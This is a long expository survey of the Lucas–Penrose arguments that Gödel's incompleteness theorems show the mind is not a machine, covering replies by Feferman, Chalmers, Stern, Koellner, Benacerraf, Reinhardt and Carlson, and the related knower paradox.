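In his reply, Penrose granted that such an algorithm was logically possible but thought it far-fetched, because it would have to deal correctly with questions that standard set theory cannot settle, and these played no part in our ancestors' survival. He thought that evolution had favoured a general capacity for understanding instead. That is plausible, but a general capacity could be computational too. Penrose also argued that AI researchers would know the procedures that had produced a robot mathematician, however complicated the robot was, and could construct its formal system from them. But the researchers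 could know how to produce the robot without knowing that its theorems were true.

### Feferman on soundness

In *Penrose's Gödelian argument*, the logician Solomon Feferman found that Penrose used "sound" in two senses. Sometimes Penrose meant that all of a system's arithmetical theorems are true, and sometimes only that those he calls P-sentences are true. A P-sentence states that a particular computation never stops. Con(F) and G(F) are equivalent to P-sentences, because each amounts to the claim that a search through all the proofs in F never finds a proof of a particular statement.

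For P-sentences, a system F that contains basic arithmetic is sound exactly when it is consistent. Suppose F proves that a computation never stops, but it does stop. Basic arithmetic is enough to trace the computation to its end, so F also proves that it stops, and F is inconsistent. Conversely, an inconsistent F proves every P-sentence, including the false ones.

Feferman also listed technical mistakes. For example, Penrose had written that adding G(F) to a consistent theory F always gives a consistent theory. This is false for the unsound theory described earlier, PA plus the negation of Con(PA). Penrose accepted the corrections, and both men thought the main argument survived them.

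A more serious doubt concerned how anyone knows that F is sound. Penrose answered that mathematicians understand what the axioms are about and see that they are true. Feferman objected that for set theory this presupposes a definite realm of infinite sets, which few philosophers of mathematics believe in. Logicians can also become confident that a theory is consistent by reducing its consistency to that of a theory they have better reasons to accept. Penrose replied that he needed only P-sentences to be definitely true or false, whatever one thinks about large infinite sets. This answers the objection about infinite sets but does not explain how one would know that F proves no false P-sentence.

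Feferman found a computational model of the mind extremely implausible, partly because mathematicians find proofs through insight rather than by searching mechanically through all possible ones. (A program need not search that way either.) But Penrose's use of Gödel's theorem did not strengthen Feferman's conviction.

### The new argument

Penrose's second argument appears in *Shadows* in a dialogue with a robot mathematician, and most reviewers overlooked it. An idealised mathematician considers a formal system F. She uses "I am F" as shorthand for "F proves exactly what humans could in principle prove", and reasons roughly as follows:

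1. Suppose that I am F.
2. My methods of proof are sound, so on this supposition F is sound.
3. Let F′ be F with "I am F" as an additional axiom. On the supposition, the new axiom is true, so F′ is sound too.
4. Therefore G(F′) is true, and F′ does not prove it.
5. I have now shown that if I am F, then G(F′) is true. If F proves whatever I can prove, then F proves this conditional.
6. F′ contains F and also has "I am F" as an axiom, so F′ proves G(F′). This contradicts line 4.
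7. So I am not F, and the same reasoning works for any other formal system.

The argument needs F′ because F alone would not produce a contradiction. The mathematician could show that if she is F, then G(F) is true, and F could prove this conditional too. But F could not then prove G(F), because "I am F" is not one of its axioms.

She infers that F is sound from the supposition that she is F and her trust in her own methods, so unlike Lucas, she does not have to examine F or take anyone's word that it is consistent. Chalmers thought that this avoided the obvious flaws of the earlier arguments. His summary began from "I know that I am F", so the argument as he put it would show only that people cannot know which formal system they are. Even this would be striking, since it would rule out discovering the system by experiment. Penrose answered that supposing "I am F" is enough, and that the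 argument therefore shows that she is not F.

### Chalmers's diagnosis

After discussions with Daryl McCullough, Chalmers came to think that the trouble lay in line 2, where the mathematician relies on her own soundness. He showed that certainty about one's own consistency already leads to a contradiction, without any mention of F. Write B(A) for "I believe A", where belief means the unassailable kind that a proof gives. Chalmers assumes that the derivability conditions D1 to D3 hold with B in place of the box. So if the mathematician can assert A with this certainty, she can assert B(A), and she knows this about herself. He also assumes that she can assert "not B(⊥)", which means that she does not believe a contradiction. She knows enough arithmetic to construct a sentence G for which she can assert G ↔ not B(G). She can then assert each of the following lines (Chalmers's derivation is slightly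 longer):

1. B(G) → B(not B(G)), from the equivalence by D1 and D2.
2. B(G) → B(B(G)), by D3.
3. B(G) → B(⊥), from lines 1 and 2, since she would believe both B(G) and its negation.
4. not B(⊥), the assumption that she is certain of her consistency.
5. not B(G), from lines 3 and 4.
6. G, from line 5 and the equivalence.
7. B(G), from line 6 by D1.

Lines 5 and 7 contradict each other. This is the proof of Gödel's second theorem, applied to beliefs. It does not assume that a program could generate the mathematician's beliefs, so she would reach the same contradiction even if she were not a machine. Chalmers concluded that Penrose had blamed the wrong assumption, and that perhaps we are sound but cannot know it unassailably. The contradiction does not arise for a mathematician who only thinks it very likely that she is consistent, because she does not assert line 4 with the certainty of a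 theorem.

McCullough (1995), in *Can Humans Escape Gödel?*, describes a theory that no program can generate but that still cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent. Its axioms are those of ZFC together with all the true sentences of arithmetic. Gödel's proof applies to it because it can define what it is to be one of its own theorems. McCullough infers that Penrose's reasoning, if it worked, would rule out every mathematical description of what an idealised human brain finds unassailable, including descriptions that no computer could simulate. Penrose would not welcome this, since he hopes for a scientific theory of the mind.

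McCullough also describes a case much like Ann's. Probes in a woman's brain read her answer to a question as soon as she believes it, and flash a light marked "yes" or "no". The experimenter asks whether the "no" light will flash. Either answer would be wrong if she believed it, so if all her beliefs are correct, she believes neither and the "no" light stays dark. But if she relies on the assumption that her beliefs are correct, she will also conclude that the light will stay dark, and that belief will make it flash, whether or not she is a machine.

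### Penrose's restriction to P-sentences

Penrose replied that a reasoner can consistently trust itself if only certain kinds of sentence count as its assertions. He imagined a reasoner that asserts every true P-sentence and nothing else, which no computer could do. In its "internal musings" the reasoner may also think, correctly, that everything it asserts is true. Chalmers's derivation does not apply to it, because his sentence G is not a P-sentence. Penrose added that this was why he had counted only P-sentences as assertions in *Shadows*.

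He is right about the imagined reasoner, but his own argument also uses sentences that are not P-sentences, such as "I am F" and the conditional in line 5, "if I am F, then G(F′)". If F has to match only the P-sentences that the mathematician asserts, it does not have to prove this conditional, which belongs to her internal musings. Then nothing shows that F′ proves G(F′). If F does have to prove such conditionals, Penrose needs some other reason to think that the paradox will not return. He suggested also allowing more complicated arithmetical sentences, but this is not enough, because "I am F" is about what humans can prove, which cannot be expressed in the language of arithmetic.

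### Truth and provability that apply to themselves

Stern, in *Penrose's New Argument and Paradox*, reconstructs the argument line by line. He writes K(x) for "the idealised human mind can prove x", which logicians call absolute provability. "I am F" becomes "for every sentence x, F proves x if and only if K(x)". In line 5 the mathematician counts a conditional containing this statement among the things she can prove, so K has to apply to a sentence that itself contains K.

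The concept of truth must similarly apply to statements that use it. The mathematician is supposed to know that everything she can prove is true. This claim contains the word "true", and it implies its own truth.

One could avoid self-application with a series of predicates K₀, K₁, K₂ and so on, each applying only to sentences containing earlier ones. But then "I am F" would be about what the mathematician can prove at one level, while her conclusion about it would belong to the next level, where F need not match her.

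If K applies to all sentences, every line of the argument follows from two principles. The first, factivity, is that whatever humans can prove is true. The second is that, given a proof of any sentence, we can infer that humans can prove it. John Myhill and Richard Montague showed in the 1960s that these two principles contradict each other in any theory with a little arithmetic, a result closely related to the knower paradox. So the principles imply both that nobody is a formal system and that somebody is.

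Stern also examines a version by Koellner that starts from "everything humans can prove is true" and "if A, then A is true". He finds that it needs two further assumptions. The first is that logical inference preserves truth, which is needed to show that F′ is sound because F′ contains everything that follows from its axioms. The second, needed to reach G(F′), is that "true" agrees with the facts of arithmetic, so that "0 = 1" does not count as true.

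These assumptions are inconsistent with "if A, then A is true". Let λ be the Liar sentence, which is equivalent to "λ is not true", and suppose that λ does not hold. Then λ is true, by the equivalence, and "not λ" is also true, by "if A, then A is true". Since inference preserves truth, "0 = 1" is then true, which we have ruled out. So λ holds, and is therefore true. But λ is equivalent to "λ is not true", so λ is also not true, which is a contradiction.

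Stern uses a sentence equivalent to "humans cannot prove this sentence" to derive a contradiction even from truth principles limited to sentences without the word "true". Without the assumption that inference preserves truth, the remaining principles are consistent, but he proves that they no longer imply that the mind is not a machine. He concludes that no consistent theory allows a straightforward version of Penrose's argument.

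The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz thinks the principles behind these paradoxes are part of our concepts of mathematical knowledge and belief. So he concludes that the concepts are subtly inconsistent and that, although this rarely matters, no serious philosophical argument can rest on them. Gödel was more hopeful, and Koellner cites his remark to the logician Hao Wang that if someone could clear up these paradoxes, "one would get a clear proof that mind is not machine".

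### What Koellner's system leaves undecided

Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, examines the new argument in a system called DTK, which extends a theory of truth by Feferman. In DTK, truth and absolute provability do apply to sentences that are themselves about truth and absolute provability. Corradini and Galvan (2024), in *A Note on Gödel's First Disjunct Formalised in DTK System*, explain that its main device is a third predicate, "determinate", for sentences that can be true or false. All arithmetical sentences are determinate, while the Liar sentence is not. One may always infer A from "A is true", but the reverse inference requires A to be determinate. Likewise, someone who has proved A must also prove that A is determinate before concluding that humans can know A.

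Penrose's argument fails at two points in this system. "I am F" concerns all the sentences of the language, including indeterminate ones, and is itself indeterminate. The mathematician therefore cannot treat it as a true axiom in line 3 or count the conditional in line 5 as knowledge.

DTK proves Gödel's disjunction, the claim that either no machine matches the mathematical powers of the human mind or there are mathematical questions that humans can never settle. But Koellner shows that it can neither prove nor refute either half, even with stronger principles about absolute provability. He also gives reasons to think that no plausible change to the theory of truth would help. So clearing up the paradoxes in this way gives neither Gödel nor the mechanist a proof.

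Corradini and Galvan (2022), in *Analysis of Penrose's Second Argument Formalised in DTK System*, try to rescue part of the argument. They take "I am F" to mean only that F proves exactly the arithmetical sentences that humans can prove. This meaning is determinate, so they hold that both disputed steps become legitimate. They argue for a weaker conclusion than Penrose's, that if some formal system matches humans in arithmetic, humans can know at least one true non-arithmetical sentence that the system does not prove. Even if this is right, a program might still output every arithmetical truth that people could ever establish, and Lucas and Penrose relied on those truths.

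In their later note, Corradini and Galvan add that a formal system might also prove arithmetical sentences that humans cannot know. They claim that humans could not then know that the system is consistent. This is false as stated, because a consistent system can prove false arithmetical sentences, which nobody can know. For example, PA plus the negation of Con(PA) proves a false sentence, yet anyone who knows that PA is consistent can work out that this theory is consistent too. The claim would be correct with "sound" in place of "consistent".

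### A proof from the Liar sentence

Stern (2018), in *Proving that the Mind is Not a Machine?*, derives that the mind is not a machine using KF, a different, well-known theory of truth that the philosopher Tim Maudlin has defended. In KF, one may infer A from "A is true", and if "A or C" is true, then A is true or C is true. Stern also assumes, as before, that everything humans can prove is true.

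Suppose that humans can prove exactly what follows from some computable list of axioms by classical logic. Classical logic proves "λ or not λ" from any axioms, so humans can prove it, and it is true. Then either λ is true or "not λ" is true. If λ is true, then λ holds, so λ is not true, which is a contradiction. If "not λ" is true, then λ does not hold, so λ is true, which we have just ruled out. Therefore no such list of axioms exists.

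Stern does not find his own proof convincing. It works only because KF proves sentences, such as "λ or not λ", that it also proves not to be true, and this peculiarity has nothing to do with human abilities. The proof also covers only programs that output every theorem of classical logic, including those about the Liar sentence. It does not rule out a program that never outputs "λ or not λ", which could still match a mathematician who declines to assert that sentence.

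## Whether people could be machines without being able to know which

In his reply to Penrose, Chalmers left open the possibility that the mind is a sound program that nobody can recognise as sound. Gödel had already allowed for this in his Gibbs lecture to the American Mathematical Society, given at Brown University on 26 December 1951. He called it a "mathematically established fact" that if mechanism is true, there are mathematical questions that people can never settle, but he did not claim to refute mechanism.

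### Gödel's disjunction

Gödel distinguished objective mathematics, which is all mathematical truths, from subjective mathematics, which is everything the human mind could prove. His theorems show that no sound formal system contains all of objective mathematics, but they leave open whether one could contain all of subjective mathematics. So he concluded that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine, even within pure mathematics, or there are absolutely undecidable problems of arithmetic, which no proof the mind could conceive would settle.

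Gödel's theorems show only that a particular system leaves some questions open. A stronger system may settle those questions, as ZFC settles the consistency of Peano arithmetic, so the theorems alone do not show that any question is absolutely undecidable.

Koellner, in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, sets out the argument for the disjunction roughly like this:

1. Suppose that some formal system F proves exactly what the mind can prove.
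2. The mind can prove only truths, so F is sound, and therefore consistent.
3. Con(F) is then true, but F does not prove it, and so the mind cannot prove it either.
4. The mind cannot refute Con(F), because Con(F) is true.
5. So Con(F) is absolutely undecidable.

In *Gödel’s incompleteness theorems, free will and mathematical thought*, Feferman notes that the argument needs only the assumption that the mind is consistent. The argument should then use Rosser's sentence instead of Con(F), since a consistent but unsound mind might refute Con(F) even if it is true. Without the assumption of consistency, the mind could match a trivial system that proves everything.

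Both halves of Gödel's disjunction could be true. Gödel believed that the mind surpasses every machine and that human reason can settle every mathematical question, but he had no proof because the paradoxes about truth and provability were still unresolved. He also accepted, in a footnote, that brain science might one day show with empirical certainty that the brain is a Turing machine and is enough to explain all mental phenomena. In 1972 the logician Georg Kreisel similarly accepted that there might be non-mathematical evidence that a given system captures all correct mathematical reasoning.

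Gödel thought that either half of his disjunction would count against materialism. He argued that if the mind surpasses every machine, it is more than the brain, which seems to be a machine with finitely many parts. If some questions are absolutely undecidable, he argued, mathematics is not our own creation, because a creator knows everything about what he has made. The second inference is weak, since people invented chess and still don't know whether White can force a win.

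### Benacerraf's conclusion

Benacerraf's *God, the Devil, and Gödel* (2003), which first appeared in 1967, tries to turn Lucas's argument into a proper proof. Benacerraf considers everything that he can prove, together with whatever follows from it by logic. He calls this set S*. He then shows that no machine W, described by its program, can meet all three of these conditions:

- Benacerraf can prove that W's output includes basic arithmetic.
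- Benacerraf can prove that everything W outputs is in S*.
- W outputs everything in S*.

Suppose W does meet them. Since he can prove only truths, S* is consistent, and he has just proved that it is. He can also prove that W's output is part of S*, so he can prove that W is consistent. He knows W's program, so he can express this result in arithmetic as Con(W). But W outputs everything in S*, including Con(W), and is therefore inconsistent by Gödel's second theorem. This is impossible, because W's output is part of a consistent set.

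Lucas would give up the claim that W outputs everything in S*. Benacerraf pointed out that one can give up either of the other two claims instead. He may be a Turing machine with a program so complex that he cannot find out which machine he is.

Suppose that an engineer gives Benacerraf a sealed box and tells him that it contains a machine with exactly his mathematical abilities. If he believes her, he can infer that the machine is consistent, but he cannot write down its Gödel sentence without seeing the program. Once he reads the program, he can write down Con(W), the formal statement that the machine is consistent, and the engineer's word gives him a reason to believe it. But if she is right, he will never be able to prove it. Someone who heard Benacerraf explain his result concluded that psychology as we know it is impossible, and Benacerraf declined to take sides. The conclusion seems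 too quick, because psychologists rely on evidence like the engineer's and do not expect mathematical proofs about people.

Lucas (1968) replied in *Satan stultified* that mechanism has no content left if we cannot know what kind of machine we are. But the claim that some program has exactly our output is definite even if nobody can name the program. By Gödel's disjunction, it also implies that there are questions of arithmetic we can never answer.

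### Epistemic arithmetic

Benacerraf's argument uses "I can prove" informally. To check which assumptions lead to trouble, logicians added an operator K to the language of PA. KA means that the idealised mathematician can know A, where knowing requires the certainty of a proof. The resulting theory, epistemic arithmetic, contains the axioms of PA, with induction extended to formulas that contain K, and four principles about knowledge:

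- She knows every truth of pure logic.
- If she knows "if A, then B" and she knows A, then she knows B.
- If she knows A, then A (factivity).
- If she knows A, then she knows that she knows A.

She also knows all of these axioms. In particular, she knows that whatever she knows is true, which is close to what Penrose assumed about mathematicians. K attaches to sentences as "not" does, which avoids the contradiction that Myhill and Montague found for a knowledge predicate.

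These assumptions are generous, since most truths of logic contain more symbols than there are particles in the observable universe, and no actual person could read them, let alone know them. Koellner grants these assumptions on purpose, because the more the mathematician can do, the easier it should be to show that she is not a machine. If one still cannot show it, the failure is more significant.

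Now suppose that she also knows that she is machine number e. That is, for every sentence S she knows "I know S if and only if machine e outputs S". The logician William Reinhardt proved in the 1980s that such knowledge contradicts the axioms. A simple version of the argument goes as follows:

1. By the diagonal lemma, there is an arithmetical sentence G for which PA proves "G if and only if machine e does not output G". She therefore knows this equivalence.
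2. She knows that if machine e outputs G, then she knows G, because she knows that she is machine e.
3. She knows that if she knows G, then G is true.
4. So she knows that if machine e outputs G, then G is true, in which case machine e does not output G. She concludes that machine e does not output G.
5. By the equivalence in line 1, she concludes that G is true. So she knows G.
6. Since she is machine e and knows G, machine e outputs G. But she knows from line 4 that it does not, and what she knows is true. This is a contradiction.

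She needs both disputed pieces of knowledge. Line 2 lets her connect the machine's output with her own knowledge, and line 3 lets her infer G from the fact that she knows G.

### Knowing that one is some machine

A man who finds an old combination lock in a drawer knows that some combination opens it. There is no combination of which he knows that it opens the lock. Similarly, "I know that there is a machine that I am" is weaker than "there is a machine that I know I am". In symbols, K comes before "there is an e" in the weaker statement and after it in the stronger one. Reinhardt separated three versions of mechanism:

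- Some machine outputs exactly what the mathematician can know.
- She knows that some machine does.
- There is a particular machine of which she knows that it does.

The contradiction above refutes only the last version. Reinhardt proved that the first is consistent with epistemic arithmetic, even with the usual axioms for the truth of sentences that don't contain the word "true". He conjectured that the second is consistent too, and Timothy Carlson proved this in 2000. So a machine can know both that it is a machine and that everything it knows is true, as long as it doesn't know which machine it is.

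Carlson's difficult proof divides the machine's knowledge into levels and uses deep results about infinite ordinal numbers. *Fast-collapsing theories* (2013) proves a weaker version by elementary methods and describes the idea behind it. One can teach a truthful machine that it is truthful, and it will stay truthful, if its earlier knowledge is "generic" in a technical sense. The knowledge that it has some program is generic. Knowledge of a particular program would cause trouble, roughly because learning that it is truthful adds to what the machine knows. A program that matched its earlier knowledge then no longer matches what it knows, although some other program does.

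The extended theory also proves Gödel's disjunction, which supports his claim to have established it. But even the second version of mechanism is consistent with the theory, so nobody can refute mechanism from the theory's axioms alone. Koellner thinks these axioms include everything Lucas and the early Penrose assumed. He suspects that people may have mistaken a good argument that we can't know which machine we are for an argument that we aren't machines. DTK, the system Koellner used for Penrose's later argument, also leaves mechanism open. The consistency proofs describe imaginary knowers that satisfy the axioms, so they don't show that anyone is a machine.

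### A machine that knows its own program

A machine can also avoid the contradiction if it knows exactly which machine it is but doesn't know that its knowledge is true. *A Dichotomy in Machine Knowledge* (2011) gives an early example of such a machine. Alexander (2013) also constructs one in *A machine that knows its own code*.

For each number n, we can list the axioms of PA, the principles about K except factivity, and the statement "I know S if and only if machine n prints S" for each sentence S. The list also includes the statement that the machine knows each of these axioms. A program can print everything that follows from the list. This program has its own number, and if that number differs from n, the list may describe the wrong machine. But Kleene's recursion theorem, which does for programs what the diagonal lemma does for sentences, guarantees that there is an n for which machine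 n prints exactly the consequences of the nth list.

Suppose the machine knows exactly the consequences of the axioms on its list. Alexander checks that these axioms are then all true of the ordinary whole numbers, so everything the machine knows is true. The machine knows which machine it is, but it cannot know that all its knowledge is true, although we can see this from outside.

A machine that knows its own program is in the same position as Peano arithmetic. It can use the diagonal lemma to construct sentences about its own knowledge, and Löb's theorem applies to it. It knows "if I know S, then S" only for sentences S that it already knows, so it does not know that it will never know 0 = 1.

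Carlson's machine does know this, but it can't turn the knowledge into the arithmetical sentence Con(F) because it doesn't know which system F matches it. Benacerraf had expected something of the kind, writing that someone ignorant of his own program could cheerfully go on proving his own consistency, "but not in an arithmetic way".

So a knower of this kind can have a full description of itself or know that it is sound, but not both. According to *The Rule of Global Necessitation* (2012), Carlson's result took so much more work because his machines know their own truthfulness. A machine can know both the program and the truthfulness of some other machines. Alexander reports that, given a suitable ordering with no infinite descent, there are machines M₀, M₁, M₂ and so on that each know the exact programs of all of them, including their own, and know that the machines earlier in the ordering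 are truthful. If the ordering does descend forever, no such machines can also know some elementary facts about computable ordinals.

### Whether there is a definite set of provable statements

All these results assume that the statements the mind could ever prove form a single, definite set. Horsten (2005), in *Remarks on the Content and Extension of the Notion of Provability*, asks whose proofs count. The philosopher Stewart Shapiro objected in 1998, as Boyer had, that anyone's lifetime output is finite, and Feferman adds that pooling everyone's proofs would not help, because the human race will probably die out. So the set has to contain what someone could prove in principle. Gödel told Hao Wang that he had in mind an individual with an unlimited life span, not the collective mind of the species.

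But it matters which individual this is. Avron (2020), in *The Problematic Nature of Gödel's Disjunctions and Lucas-Penrose's Theses*, points out that mathematicians disagree about what counts as a proof. Constructivists reject the general use of the principle "A or not A". Some set theorists are sure of axioms beyond ZFC about very large infinite sets, which others see no reason to believe. Such disputes also affect what mathematicians can know about arithmetic, although Penrose thought he could set them aside because his argument needs only arithmetical statements. If a mathematician knows that an additional axiom I is true, she also knows that ZFC plus I is consistent, which is an arithmetical statement of the kind Penrose uses. Someone who doubts I may have no way to know it. By Penrose's own reasoning, the two mathematicians would then have minds of different power.

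A single person's abilities also change. Avron doubts that Archimedes would have found Gödel's theorems by working alone, even if he had lived for ever, since his culture lacked even the number zero. Suppose Lucas learns from brain research that the arithmetical truths he could have established last year are exactly the theorems of F. He can now infer Con(F), which he could not have done last year. There is no contradiction, because F describes his mind as it was before he learnt this. Gödel once objected to Turing that the mind is "not static, but constantly developing", and Avron wonders why Gödel did not apply this to his own disjunction.

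Avron's conclusion that the disjunction is too vague to be an established mathematical fact is perhaps too harsh. No formal system proves exactly the truths of arithmetic. So on any precise definition of "provable by the mind" that makes only truths provable, either no machine can list exactly the provable statements of arithmetic or some truths are absolutely undecidable. But which half holds can depend on the definition. If "provable" means provable in PA, a machine can list everything provable, and Con(PA) is undecidable. If it means provable in some sound formal system, every truth is provable, because PA remains sound when any truth is added as an axiom. The idealised mathematician is supposed to fall somewhere between these extremes. Unless someone can say which new axioms she might come to accept, and on what grounds, there may be no fact about whether a machine matches her.

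### A mind with fixed rules and an open language

Feferman thought participants in the debate had confused how the mathematical mind works with everything it can prove. A mechanist presumably wants to explain how people produce proofs, and a list of all possible theorems would not explain this. Even if the mind follows the rules of a formal system, it still has to choose which rule to apply at each step, and two people who follow the same rules can produce quite different mathematics.

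Feferman also thought that ordinary formal systems are a poor model of mathematical thought because their language is fixed. The induction axioms of Peano arithmetic cover only properties that its language can express. But a mathematician who accepts induction accepts it for any property, and applies it to new concepts without adopting a new axiom. Feferman called such principles open-ended schemas. He proposed that a finite number of them completely constrain mathematical thought, while its vocabulary can always grow.

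For example, someone who reasons by PA's principles might acquire the concept of truth for sentences of arithmetic, which the language of PA can't define. Using the ordinary rules for this concept, she can prove by induction on the length of proofs that every theorem of PA is true. It follows that PA is consistent. She has gone beyond PA by applying the same schema of induction to a new concept.

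Feferman offered this rather speculative suggestion as a way of straddling the two halves of Gödel's disjunction. The rules are finite, as mechanism requires, but they do not determine a fixed set of theorems. He believed something like it was true, though he did not accept a mechanistic view of the mind as a whole. He admitted that Gödel's theorems can refute neither this view nor ordinary mechanism.

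New concepts can be faulty, as Feferman also noted. One example is the concept of a feasible number, meaning a number that someone could actually count up to. Zero is feasible, and if a number is feasible, the next one seems to be feasible too. By induction, every number is then feasible, which is absurd. So a person who follows good schemas still needs some judgement about which concepts to apply them to.

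The proposal contains little about where new concepts come from. If a program could generate all the concepts people will ever use and the principles that govern them, a program could also list everything people will ever be able to prove with them. Gödel's disjunction would apply to that list in the usual way. If no program could generate those concepts and principles, mechanism in its original form is false, but Gödel's theorems don't show that no program could.

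## The knower paradox and what one can know about one's own knowledge

The idealised mathematician of epistemic arithmetic knows that whatever she knows is true, and no contradiction follows as long as she does not know which machine she is. The absence of a contradiction depends partly on the theory's grammar. K goes in front of a sentence, as "not" does, so she cannot pick out a sentence by name and say whether she knows it. English speakers often do this, as in "Ann knows everything her brother knows". They can also say "Nobody knows this sentence", and then the same principles about knowledge lead to a contradiction within a few lines.

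### A sentence that nobody can know

Let N be the sentence that states that nobody knows N. If someone knew N, it would be true, and so nobody would know it. Therefore nobody knows N, which means that N is true.

So far N resembles Gödel's sentence, which is true but unprovable. But we have just proved N, and people who follow a proof know its conclusion. So someone does know N, and N is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Reference and Paradox* (2008) derives the contradiction in much this way and compares N to the Liar sentence. The Liar leads to a contradiction whether we call it true or untrue, while N seems to be consistently "true but unknown" until someone proves it.

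David Kaplan and Richard Montague published the knower paradox in 1960. They were studying a puzzle about a teacher who announces a surprise exam. Jerzak (2017), in *Non-Classical Knowledge*, explains that they took the announcement to refer to itself: either there will be an exam next week that you won't know about on the morning it is given, or you can't know what I am now telling you. The knower paradox drops the exam and keeps only the second part, that you can't know what the teacher is now telling you.

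### Where the proof uses each premise

Let K(S) mean that some particular person knows the sentence S, which arithmetic refers to by its code. According to de Vos, Verbrugge and Kooi (2023), in *Solutions to the Knower Paradox in the Light of Haack’s Criteria*, Kaplan and Montague used a sentence D equivalent to K(not D). The sentence "not D" is then equivalent to "not K(not D)", so it can serve as N. They needed three premises:

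- Factivity: if she knows N, then N.
- Known factivity: she knows that if she knows N, then N.
- Closure: if she knows A, and B follows from A by logic and elementary arithmetic, then she knows B.

The proof runs as follows:

1. N ↔ not K(N), by the diagonal lemma.
2. K(N) → N, by factivity.
3. K(N) → not K(N), from lines 1 and 2.
4. not K(N), from line 3.
5. N, from lines 1 and 4.
6. K(K(N) → N), by known factivity.
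7. K(N), from line 6 by closure, because lines 1 to 5 derive N from "K(N) → N" using only logic and arithmetic.

Lines 4 and 7 contradict each other.

Real people do not satisfy closure, because they miss most consequences of what they know. Grim (1988) argues in *Truth, Omniscience, and the Knower* that the premises cannot all hold of anyone, so the ideal they describe is incoherent, not just unattained. He draws the same conclusion about "knowable in principle" and the knowledge of an omniscient God.

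### Montague's rule and Thomason's believer

In 1963 Montague replaced known factivity and closure with a single rule: from a proof of A, infer K(A). Petzolt (2008) states the resulting theorem in *A Paradox Remains*. A theory is inconsistent if it contains this rule, factivity for every sentence, and arithmetic without induction. Lines 1 to 5 now prove N, and the rule then gives K(N), which contradicts N. Stern found the same contradiction in Penrose's argument.

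Montague's version applies to any predicate that satisfies factivity and the rule, including "is necessary". It needs no premise about logical consequence, but it still relies on factivity being known, because the rule applies to every axiom, including factivity.

Halbach and Horsten (2021), in *Self-Referential Gettier Sentences*, ask what justifies the rule. Someone who has proved N believes it, has a good reason to believe it, and is right. If knowledge is justified true belief, she knows N. But most philosophers gave up that definition after Edmund Gettier attacked it in 1963. A man who reads the correct time off a stopped clock has a justified true belief, yet he doesn't know what time it is. Halbach and Horsten argue that N can, without contradiction, be another such case. It is harder to explain why she doesn't know N, because the man was right by luck, while the proof of N involves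 no luck and no false step.

Since people plainly have false beliefs, one might hope to escape by claiming only to believe. Richmond Thomason closed off this route in 1980. Suppose that a woman believes elementary arithmetic and everything that follows from her beliefs, and that whenever she believes something, she believes that she believes it. Suppose also that she believes every statement of the form "if I believe S, then S". Let M be a sentence that elementary arithmetic proves equivalent to "she does not believe M". Then:

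1. She believes "if I believe M, then M".
2. She believes "if M, then I do not believe M", from the equivalence.
3. She believes "I do not believe M", from lines 1 and 2.
4. She believes M, from line 3 and the equivalence.
5. She believes "I believe M", because she is aware of her beliefs.

Her beliefs in lines 3 and 5 contradict each other, so she believes everything, including 0 = 1. No step assumes that any of her beliefs is true. Thomason's conclusion is milder than Montague's because such a believer could exist, though her beliefs would be worthless. Chalmers's contradiction for Penrose is closely related, although his mathematician is certain only that she is consistent.

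Halbach and Horsten mention another principle, which does not assume that justified beliefs are always true: if you justifiably believe that you have no justified belief in A, then you have none. Combined with ordinary logic and a rule like Montague's for justified belief, it still leads to a contradiction. Some philosophers find the principle plausible, but Halbach and Horsten suggest that the contradiction may be good evidence against it.

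### The comparison with Löb's theorem

If we replace "she knows" with "PA proves", N becomes the Gödel sentence of PA. Closure still holds, and factivity is true because PA is sound. But by Löb's theorem, PA proves □S → S only if it proves S, so line 6 fails and no contradiction follows.

De Vos and colleagues describe two logics that separate these facts. The logic GL contains the general principles about provability that PA can prove. Robert Solovay's GLS contains those that are true, including □S → S for every S. GLS is consistent because it lacks the rule for putting a box in front of any theorem. GL is roughly what a reasoner can establish about her own proofs, and GLS is what an outsider can truthfully say about them. The knower paradox arises because we expect a person to know, about her own knowledge, the kind of principles that GLS states from an outsider's position.

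Provability lacks known factivity, but giving it up for knowledge is harder to justify. The soundness of PA is a substantial mathematical claim, whereas "what is known is true" looks like part of the meaning of "know".

### Changing the grammar

Montague himself responded by going back to operators like the K of epistemic arithmetic. "Whatever is known is true" then becomes a schema with a separate instance for each sentence, so the mathematician who says "whatever I know is true" can no longer make her general claim in a single statement. Halbach and Horsten add that one cannot even deny the schema properly in the same language. They see no reason why "whatever is known is true" should differ in its logical form from "whatever is green is coloured".

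Treating knowledge as an operator does not prevent the paradox if the language regains the ability to generalise over sentences. In *Operators in the Paradox of the Knower*, Grim adds variables for whole sentences to elementary arithmetic and uses sentences as codes for formulas, as Gödel used numbers. The extended system is consistent if elementary arithmetic is, but it has a diagonal lemma for operators, which Grim uses to construct the paradox with K as an operator. Conversely, Brian Skyrms and others have described knowledge-like predicates that avoid the paradox because they are less expressive. Grim concludes that expressive power matters, whether knowledge is treated as a predicate or an operator.

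Skyrms's system blocks the paradox by excluding N and similar sentences. De Vos and colleagues object that this also excludes harmless sentences of Gödel's kind, and that nobody has given a reason for the exclusion apart from the paradox.

Another suggestion is that people know propositions, the contents of sentences, so it is a mistake to apply K to a sentence. Grim answers that the paradox returns if we define K(S) as "S expresses a proposition that she knows".

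Laan (2025), in *Modal syntactic predicates and their semantics*, argues that philosophers abandoned modal predicates too quickly after Montague. Without them, one cannot state claims such as "every analytic truth is necessary" in the usual way. Stern has shown that many of the usual principles about necessity still hold in predicate form if one restricts the names that a theory gives to sentences. Laan examines the difficulties with this restriction and proves a theorem about when such paradoxes arise. Laan also uses the paradoxes as a test and finds that Øystein Linnebo's account of mathematics in terms of what is possible is incoherent as it stands.

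### Levels of knowledge

In 1983 C. Anthony Anderson kept self-reference but replaced K with a series K₀, K₁, K₂ and so on. Knowledge at every level is factive and closed under consequence, but a person knows only at level 1 that her level-0 knowledge is factive, and so on upwards. If N states that she does not know N at level 0, the proof gives "not K₀(N)" at line 4 and K₁(N) at line 7, which are compatible. She learns N by working out that she did not know it at level 0.

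De Vos and colleagues compare the levels of knowledge to the theories PA, PA plus Con(PA), and so on, each of which proves something the previous one could not. They rate Anderson's solution above those of Skyrms and Solovay. The philosopher Francesca Poggiolesi objected that Anderson changes the notion of proof from level to level without a reason. De Vos and colleagues reply that people can gain knowledge both from formal proofs and from informal ones that go beyond the formal system, but one such informal step hardly shows that there are infinitely many kinds of knowing. They also concede that nobody has yet given a reason, apart from the paradox, for having more than one level of knowledge.

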